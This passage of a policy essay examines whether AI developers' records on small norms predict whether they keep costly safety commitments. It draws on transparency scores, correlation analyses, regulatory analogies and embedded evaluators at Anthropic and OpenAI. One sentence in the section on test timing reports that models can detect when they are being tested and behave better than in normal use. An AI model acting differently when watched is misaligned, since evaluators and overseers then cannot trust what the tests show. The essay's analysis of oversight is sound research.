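| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment | Yes, immediately | Reportedly not | No | Broken? |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards at the High cyber level (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Disputed | No | "Clarified" on release day | Broken? |
| OpenAI: no release at the Critical level without sufficient safeguards (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes | Yes | No | Kept? |
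| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes | Partly | No | Kept? |
| OpenAI: block models that fail alignment tests (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Yes | Yes | No public sign | Kept? |
| OpenAI: safeguards that don't depend on rivals | No public sign | Not due | April 2025 | Revised |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | No public sign | Not due | February 2026 | Revised |
| Google DeepMind: hold models until safeguards are ready | No public sign | Not due | In later versions | Revised |
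| Meta: stop developing a model with critical risks | No public sign | Not due | By mid-2026 | Revised? |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Yes | Yes | Not these limits | Kept? |
| Anthropic: access for outside evaluators | Yes, immediately | Yes | No | Kept |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before using new models in research | Not yet | Not due | No | Never tested |
| xAI, Mistral and Zhipu: the Seoul promise to halt | No public sign | Not due | No | Never tested |

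The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have published no framework, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework does not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Outsiders would therefore struggle to say when these companies' promises had come due.

The tally depends heavily on how one reads the question marks. Resolving every doubt in the developers' favour gives six promises kept and none broken, while resolving every doubt against them gives one kept and four broken, with GPT-6.1 Astra and the Pentagon contract treated as new decisions.

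## Do the small and large records line up across developers?

No published study seems to have tested whether developers that follow small norms are also more likely to keep costly commitments. But several groups have scored developers on rough proxies for each, so the scores can be compared. In one case they agree almost perfectly, though this is much less informative than it looks.

### The White House commitments

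In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

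Two of the eight commitments, public reporting and securing model weights, suit the question fairly well. Public reporting has seven indicators, such as whether a company describes its model's limitations and publishes safety evaluations. Outsiders can check these easily, and most take little effort to meet. Securing model weights has three indicators: storing the weights safely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Doing these properly costs money and slows down a company's own researchers.

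The average score was 64% for public reporting and 17% for weight security. The 17% counts Palantir as zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Palantir gets full marks by default because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models, and that raises the weight security average to 23%. The table leaves Palantir out.

| | Public reporting | Weight security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon, Google | 86% | 33% |
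| IBM, Nvidia | 86% | 0% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | 71% | 67% |
| Cohere, Meta | 71% | 0% |
| Salesforce, Stability AI | 57% | 0% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI | 43% | 0% |
| Apple | 14% | 0% |

A rank correlation compares the order in which two measures place the companies and ignores the size of the gaps between them. For these 15 companies it is 0.53. That is just above the 0.51 or so that 15 cases need to pass the usual test of statistical significance. (Including Palantir with its default marks would cut it to 0.31, so a single questionable score can make a large difference.)

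However, the correlation comes entirely from the difference between two groups. Six of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They average 81% on public reporting, compared with 56% for the other nine, and only they scored above zero on weight security. Within the six, the rank correlation is just 0.07. It can't be calculated for the other nine, because they all scored zero on weight security. Public reporting scores therefore help distinguish leading developers from companies like Adobe, a distinction most people can already make. The scores show no sign of a relationship among the leading developers, though six companies are too few to rule one out.

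Some of the zeros may also be reasonable. IBM and Meta let anyone download the weights of their main models, so they have less to protect than OpenAI does, at least after release.

A more serious problem is that both scores depend on what companies disclose. A zero for weight security means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the weights are easy to steal. Suppose two companies guard their weights equally well, but one publishes a page about its access controls and the other doesn't because it thinks a description would help thieves. Only the first gets points, although public reporting was the one commitment of the eight that required companies to publish anything. A company that likes to publish will tend to do well on both measures whatever its security is like, so the 0.53 correlation partly reflects how much companies disclose.

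Self-description can also hide poor conduct. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues chose not to use journalism or leaks, which is fair to the companies but excludes much of the evidence that would embarrass them.

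### Nearly perfect agreement in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026. Its six domains include Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing, which covers practices such as publishing system prompts and reporting incidents. Developers with the same grade share the average of their ranks.

| | Information Sharing | Rank | Safety Frameworks | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
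| Anthropic | B+ | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | B- | 2.5 | C+ | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | 2.5 | C | 3 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | C- | 4 |
| xAI | D | 6 | D | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | 6 | D- | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | D | 6 | D- | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |
| Mistral | D- | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between Information Sharing and Safety Frameworks is 0.98. This would nearly settle the question if Information Sharing measured developers' records on small norms and Safety Frameworks measured whether they keep costly safety commitments.

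But one panel of seven reviewers gave both sets of grades, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company will probably grade it a little generously in every domain they cover. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the graders overlapped. The domains also share some content. Information Sharing includes an indicator on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, so a company without a framework can lose marks in both domains.

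Taking the two measures from different people helps show how much this matters. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about things like training data, risks and how people use the models. Eight of those companies are also in the AI Safety Index. For these eight, the institute's own two grades have a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation falls to about 0.7 when the transparency scores replace the institute's Information Sharing grades.

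Replacing the framework grades as well lowers the correlation further. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The rank correlation is 0.54 across the six companies that have both a framework score and a transparency score. Part of the drop may come from the change in companies, and a correlation among six companies must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Still, the near-perfect agreement seems to depend on one panel grading everything.

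Even an independent framework score measures only a document, which the developer may not follow. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may be too high for companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It concludes that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

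The correlation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on which outcome is used to measure the large record. The four developers with the best framework grades are the same four that the institute says weakened or voided their pledges to pause, so they would rank last if the measure were whether a developer had left its strongest promise unchanged. That would be a bad measure, since DeepSeek and Alibaba never made such a promise and so couldn't weaken one.

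The grades might be more useful as predictions, because the reviewers used evidence up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI had to decide what to do about GPT-6 Astra. One could check whether the developers with better grades behaved better afterwards. But since then only OpenAI and Anthropic have visibly had to keep or break a costly commitment, and two developers are too few to show a correlation.

### Developers whose records diverge

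IBM has the best record on small norms of any company in these data. It scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's three editions, and it was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed training data. But by December 2025 it hadn't kept its larger promise, made at the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework.

The explanation is probably commercial. IBM sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and the three most transparent companies in the index all focus on business customers. A safety framework for catastrophic risks does less to win those customers, and IBM's models are not among the most capable. Its transparency therefore seems to be good evidence of what its customers want. Publishing a framework is less demanding than keeping a promise to halt, so IBM's case shows only that a good record on small norms can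 fail to predict a moderately demanding safety step.

Anthropic's small and large records diverge in a more worrying way. It has the top grade for Information Sharing, and it says that all its bots obey robots.txt, including the kind of fetcher that OpenAI and Perplexity exempt. But it dropped the industry's best-known promise to pause. It revised the promise openly rather than breaching it, and it has kept other costly commitments. Even so, anyone who predicted from its small record in 2025 that the promise would last another year would have been wrong.

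OpenAI shows the opposite mismatch, with a small record that looks worse than its large one. Among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in every edition, it fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025. It has also published system cards without risk tiers and stopped promising that its fetcher would obey robots.txt. Yet it provides the clearest cases of a developer delaying or shelving a model because of test results. Its large record is still mixed, because the company seems to have broken its promise about computing power for alignment. A correlation across developers has to reduce such a record to one number, which may be the wrong way to describe a company that keeps some costly promises and breaks others.

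xAI's records do line up. It tied for the lowest transparency score, at 14, and its safety documents came out late. Stelling and colleagues add that its draft framework contained specific thresholds, which the results of Grok 4's cyber tests exceeded in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. A draft is not a firm promise, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But an outsider who was already suspicious because of the late documents would have been right to check what happened to the thresholds.

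One could cite xAI as evidence that a developer's record on small norms predicts its record on large ones, and IBM or Anthropic as evidence against it. Individual cases can't settle the question, and statistics don't help much with so few developers.

### What nine developers can show

With nine developers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. None of the better evidence from people or ordinary firms suggests a relationship that strong. A more realistic guess might be 0.15, the correlation between integrity test scores and misconduct in employers' records. A researcher would need about 346 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With nine, the chance is about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no relationship.

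A correlation of exactly zero among nine developers would be equally uninformative, because its 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.66 to 0.66. Citing that result as proof that small norms don't matter would be the same mistake as relying on the 0.98.

The existing data also give researchers too many pairs of commitments to choose from. The eight White House commitments form 28 pairs. Even if none were related, one or two pairs would be expected to pass the 5% test by chance, and a researcher could then come up with a reason for focusing on one of them. Comparing weight security with public reporting, as this section does, is defensible, but other choices could be too.

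### How far a record should move an estimate

Even without a measured correlation, you can calculate how much a small record should matter under different assumptions. If the rounded figures from the doctors' student files applied to developers, 80% of those that will keep a costly commitment would have a clean record on some small norm, as would 60% of those that will break it. For a developer with a 50% chance of keeping the commitment, a clean record would then raise that chance to 57%, and a bad one would lower it to 33%.

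Checking three norms provides three times as much evidence as checking one if the norms are independent, meaning that once you know which type a developer is, its record on one norm doesn't help you predict its record on another. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is 80/60, or 1.33. Three independent clean records give 1.33³, or about 2.37, which raises the probability to 70%. Three bad records lower it to 11%.

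But one decision often determines several outcomes. Perhaps the same overworked team writes the system card, the training-data summary and the incident reports. In the extreme case, developers always keep or break all three norms together, so the second and third add no information and the estimates stay at 57% and 33%.

The middle column of the next table is probably more realistic than either extreme. It assumes that half of all developers make a single decision that settles all three norms, while the other half decide on each norm independently. This gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two norms among developers of the same type.

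| Chance of keeping the commitment | Three independent norms | Three related norms | Three norms that always go together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean on all three | 70% | 62% | 57% |
| Bad on all three | 11% | 31% | 33% |

When the norms are related, three clean records provide rather less evidence than two clean records on independent norms. Three bad records provide hardly more evidence than one, because three separate lapses are rare even among developers that break their commitments. When a developer violates all three norms, a single shared decision is therefore the cause about nine times out of ten.

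Observers therefore need to find out whether breaches, such as the risk tiers missing from three of OpenAI's system cards, had separate causes before adding them up.

### A study that could be done

In a better study, researchers would need to publish their list of norms and scoring rules before collecting any data, then keep both unchanged for several years. The transparency index shows the problem with changing them. Among the six companies in every edition, the order nearly reversed between 2023 and 2025, with a rank correlation of about -0.66. If developers' habits really changed that fast, a record on small norms would be out of date before anyone could use it. But only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in the 2025 edition, so the reversal may reflect new questions more than new behaviour.

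The scoring rules need a lot of detail, because assessors disagree even about simple facts. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws didn't cover problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues concluded that they did and gave OpenAI the point. Assessors also disagree about how many companies failed to publish the framework they had promised at Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty companies that had eventually signed. Stelling and colleagues name six, and they list IBM neither among the companies that published nor among those that didn't.

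Scorers seem to agree more often when the criteria are clear. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their yes-or-no judgements. Two people awarding points at random at the same average rate would have agreed on about half. The scorers for the transparency index had more detailed definitions and agreed on 89%.

Next, the researchers would need far more outcomes than the handful of halts and near-halts so far. Less demanding commitments come due more often. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Such events usually call for extra safeguards rather than a halt. Promises to give evaluators access, or to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, also come due repeatedly.

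Repeated observations help less than their number suggests, because the same managers are behind all of one developer's decisions. Suppose 12 developers each have 16 commitments come due over two years, for a total of 192, and that the outcomes for any one developer correlate at 0.2. If each developer also has a single score for its small record, the 192 outcomes are worth only

192 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 48

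independent cases. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.4 reliably, but not one of 0.15. Running the study for longer would add little, since with 12 developers the number can never rise above 60.

Researchers can get around this limit by comparing each developer with itself. If a developer's system cards become later and less detailed over six months, they can check whether it is more likely to break a commitment in the next six. This comparison controls for lasting differences in size, wealth and business model, which seem to drive much of the agreement in the existing scores. It doesn't control for changes in scrutiny, so researchers should also record how many watchdogs and journalists were following each developer at the time.

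One group of people should score the small norms and another the commitments. The second group should work from summaries that leave out the names of the companies and models. A summary might read: "Developer F promised extra safeguards if a model passed a certain test. A model passed it in March. Developer F released the model in April with two of the three safeguards." Some scorers will recognise the case anyway. The researchers can ask scorers to guess who Developer F is, then check whether the results change when they exclude scores from those who guessed correctly.

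A separate panel should grade how demanding each commitment is before anyone knows whether it will be kept, perhaps by the weeks of delay or lost revenue that keeping it would involve. The study could then test whether the small record predicts equally well whether developers keep commitments that delay them by a day and by a month. If the relationship weakens as commitments become more demanding, nobody should use small norms to predict a halt. If it holds steady up to the most demanding commitments in the data, it would be reasonable to guess, though not conclude, that it extends to a halt.

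The work of collecting the evidence is probably manageable. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six companies alongside their own team. On average, the agent found additional material for 13 of the 100 indicators per company and missed material for 8, although people still had to check whether what it found was relevant. Developers could reduce the work further by listing their voluntary commitments and what they have done about each, as Anthropic already does on a web page. Such a list at least gives researchers something to check.

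The researchers may not get companies' cooperation, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report that year, down from 74% in 2024.

The hardest part is finding evidence about the commitments that doesn't come from the developers. Without it, the study would repeat the main flaw of the White House scores. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish their findings, or share them with researchers in confidence, they could supply much of the missing evidence. If their reports go only to the companies and the government, outsiders will still have to rely mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

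## How should such a record be used, and what happens once it counts?

For decades, regulators in other fields have used records of minor violations to decide whom to inspect, to punish repeat offenders more heavily, and to go easier on companies with clean records. Some of these uses can work even if the record predicts very little, because companies behave differently when they know a violation will affect how the regulator treats them later.

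### Harrington's two groups

In the 1980s American firms seemed to obey pollution rules better than they had any financial reason to. Inspections were infrequent and fines were rare, yet compliance was fairly high. The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, which Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, sets out and then modifies. It works like this:

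1. The regulator puts every firm in either an ordinary group or a target group. It inspects the target group more often and fines violators there more heavily.
2. When an inspector catches a firm in the ordinary group breaking the rule, the regulator moves it to the target group.
3. A firm can leave the target group only if an inspector finds it complying.
4. Each firm knows all this and does whatever costs it least in the long run.

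Suppose (with invented numbers) that obeying a pollution rule costs a firm $12,000 a year. Each year the regulator inspects 10% of the ordinary group, where it only warns violators, and half of the target group, where it fines them $10,000. The firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

The firm complies while it is in the target group, even though a year of compliance costs $12,000, which is more than the largest possible fine. Violating there would cost it only $5,000 a year in fines on average. But if it complies, it will leave the group after two years on average, and can then violate for about ten years before an inspector catches it again. In today's money, complying whenever it is in the target group costs about $35,600, while violating forever costs $50,000.

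The regulator never collects a fine from this firm, which fits what Harrington was trying to explain. But the firm obeys the rule only about one year in six. To make it obey in the ordinary group too, the regulator would have to raise the expected fine there to at least $12,000, the same as it would need without groups. Friesen shows that this is true in general, so targeting helps only a regulator that accepts partial compliance. Partial compliance may be acceptable for late documents, but it would not be reassuring if a developer halted for only one dangerous model in six.

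Friesen also found that the regulator may not need the record. In the example, it could stop inspecting the ordinary group and move 10% of its members, chosen by lottery, to the target group each year. Firms would face the same odds and behave the same way, and the regulator would need half as many inspections. The lottery works because all the firms in the model are alike, so their records don't show which are worse. But the lottery can't achieve very high compliance or enforce rules that are very expensive to obey.

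*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two such groups. Their compliance didn't change as sharply as Harrington's model predicts.

Some evidence also counts against concentrating penalties on repeat offenders. In data on American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that rarely violate. This was because a regulator seldom has to carry out a threat against these firms, so it can threaten many of them while imposing few sanctions, not because the firms were more responsive to threats. This suggests that the penalty for an AI developer's first late system card should be credible, even if the developer has a good record.

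### Finding the dangerous workplaces

Real firms differ, so a record can also help inspectors find the worst ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, once chose some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used those inspections to measure what inspections achieve. Without the random choice, inspected workplaces would tend to look worse than others simply because OSHA goes to dangerous places.

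Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction, so a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well.

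Past injuries seem a more useful guide to future injuries than past violations are. But inspectors who rely on injury counts visit many workplaces that follow every rule, and miss workplaces that under-report injuries or whose dangers haven't hurt anyone yet, according to an article for the Center for Progressive Reform. The writer and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania planned to test whether other warning signs, including financial trouble and breaches of unrelated rules, could help identify dangerous workplaces. Their hypothesis is the same idea as the weak form of the claim about AI developers. This approach also suits AI developers better than injury counts do, because none of their models has yet caused a catastrophe.

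### Exempting the good ones

Some regulators inspect companies with good records less often, which British officials call earned recognition. OSHA's version, the Voluntary Protection Programs, exempts approved workplaces from routine inspections. OSHA says members' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But a workplace generally needs a below-average rate to join, so the figure mostly reflects which workplaces OSHA admits.

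In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some members of OSHA's programme had higher injury rates than their industries. It also found that OSHA had let some workplaces stay in the programme after deaths that involved safety violations, and had never properly assessed whether the programme worked. An exemption makes such mistakes hard to correct, because the regulator stops collecting the evidence that would reveal them.

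### Broken windows at the SEC

In October 2013, SEC chair Mary Jo White announced that the agency would pursue even very small violations. She borrowed the idea from the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that dealing with minor disorder prevents serious crime. In September 2014, the SEC charged 34 people and companies over late reports of share ownership and trades.

SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar objected that an agency that makes every rule a priority has no priorities. Other critics said that cases over late forms were an easy way to raise the SEC's enforcement totals and took staff away from fraud cases. The SEC moved away from the policy after White left in 2017.

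Executives with serious legal records were more likely to file reports late, so late filing is a reason to look more closely at someone. But fining late filers would prevent fraud only if lateness caused fraud, or if the fine changed whatever causes both. Otherwise, people who commit fraud would just learn to file on time, and the SEC would lose a clue.

### Volkswagen and the trucking scores

Volkswagen is the clearest case of a company improving an indicator without improving what it was meant to measure. Regulators tested diesel cars in laboratories, following a published routine. Volkswagen's software detected the routine from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers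 at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments.

Developers usually game a record like this without committing fraud. For example, a developer that knows people will count the days until its system card appears can publish a shorter card or call a release experimental.

Companies can also respond by challenging the indicator itself. Shippers, brokers and insurers had begun using FMCSA's scores to choose trucking companies, so a carrier with a bad score could lose business. Carriers complained that the scores were unreliable for small fleets, depended on which states a carrier drove through, and counted crashes that weren't the carrier's fault. Safety groups wanted the scores to stay public. In December 2015 Congress ordered FMCSA to remove freight carriers' scores from public view, but bus companies' scores stayed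 public.

The scores predict crashes across large groups of carriers, but a customer who drops one small carrier over its score will often have misjudged that carrier. FMCSA could still use the hidden scores to choose which carriers to investigate, where a mistake does much less damage.

A record is only useful if its owner can't start a new one. Some carriers escape their records by closing and registering again under a new name. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that new applicants with signs of having done this were about three times as likely as other new applicants to have severe crashes.

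### Using a developer's record

Treating an AI developer's breach as a reason to inspect it is much safer than treating a clean record as a reason not to. In the earlier example, 80% of the developers that would keep a costly commitment had clean records, as did 60% of those that would break it, so a clean record raised the estimated chance that a developer would keep the commitment from 50% to 57%. If a clean record earns an exemption from inspection, opportunists have more reason to keep one, and these shares might rise to 96% and 94%. A clean record would then raise the estimate only to 50.5%, and nearly every developer would avoid inspection.

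Regulators also have little need to exempt any developer from inspection. OSHA has to choose which workplaces to inspect because it oversees millions, but only about a dozen companies train the most capable models. Inspectors could visit all of them and use their records on small norms to decide what to ask. For example, they could ask OpenAI to show them the risk tiers missing from its system cards, and ask Google when it finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

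A target group like Harrington's might still help with documents. A developer that published late could face quarterly reviews until it had a clean year. But being in the group probably wouldn't make a developer halt. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, argues that cooperation between regulators and firms depends on firms caring enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains of evasion. A developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead may not care enough about them.

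Unpredictable checks are harder to game than fixed ones. Suppose observers have time to check only five of 20 norms each quarter, and a developer is breaking three. If observers always check the same five, the developer can keep those and break three others indefinitely without being caught. If they choose five at random each quarter, they have a 60% chance of finding at least one breach in the first quarter, and 94% within three quarters. Publishing the full list in advance, but not each quarter's selection, would keep the record comparable over time.

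The timing of tests matters for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in normal use, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if their developers never intended it.

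A harder problem is that developers can avoid a bad record by disclosing less or by not looking for problems. METR has acknowledged that disclosure requirements could discourage developers from discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. One remedy is a smaller penalty for breaches that developers report themselves. If outsiders would discover a breach 30% of the time, and the fine is $1 million, staying quiet costs $300,000 on average. A fine slightly below $300,000 for self-reported breaches would make reporting worthwhile and barely weaken the deterrent against the breach itself. Watchdogs could likewise penalize self-reported breaches less in their scores. But if outsiders would almost never find the breach, even a very small penalty for reporting it is enough to keep a developer quiet.

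### Watching from the inside

Outsiders would rely much less on developers' records on small norms if they could check whether a model was over its threshold. In 2026 a few evaluators could nearly do this.

In May, before it began working inside Anthropic, METR (2026) published a review of part of the company's February risk report, using some non-public material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey response as negative, a small breach of fair reporting that readers can't catch if they see only a summary of the survey.

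The later assessment was more thorough. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between August and late October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, which outsiders could not have learned from data on crawlers or system cards.

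However, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, is believable, but outsiders can't check it.

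OpenAI's programme is more restricted. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and on November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI assessments. The terms come from METR, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

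| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Selected models, data and staff | A few models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
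| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the assessors hear from an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

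OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, though he is glad it exists. OpenAI has therefore kept only part of the promise so far. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for judging a promise to halt, because a dangerous model may only ever be used internally. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

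OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for security flaws, but it could erase mistakes from a developer's record. METR avoided this in its May review by publishing its original findings alongside an updated version and recommending that people read the original.

A more basic objection is that the evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. The staffing problem looks the easiest to solve, because at the scale of METR's first assessment, about thirty people could staff permanent teams inside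 a dozen developers.

Legal authority is harder to give evaluators, and without it they can only observe, and perhaps report, a company's decision to halt or continue. They also can't know in advance what its managers will decide. But they can find out whether the tests were finished, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled the safety staff, so they have to infer much less from the date on a system card.

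The terms of access also create a small norm, because outsiders can see whether a developer renews an evaluator's access and, where the evaluator may publish this, how many requests it refuses. Restricting access as a model approached a threshold would be a more relevant warning sign than publishing a document late, but only if evaluators could announce the restriction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a statement about whether the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Evaluators could add a similar statement about any access that a company had refused or withdrawn.
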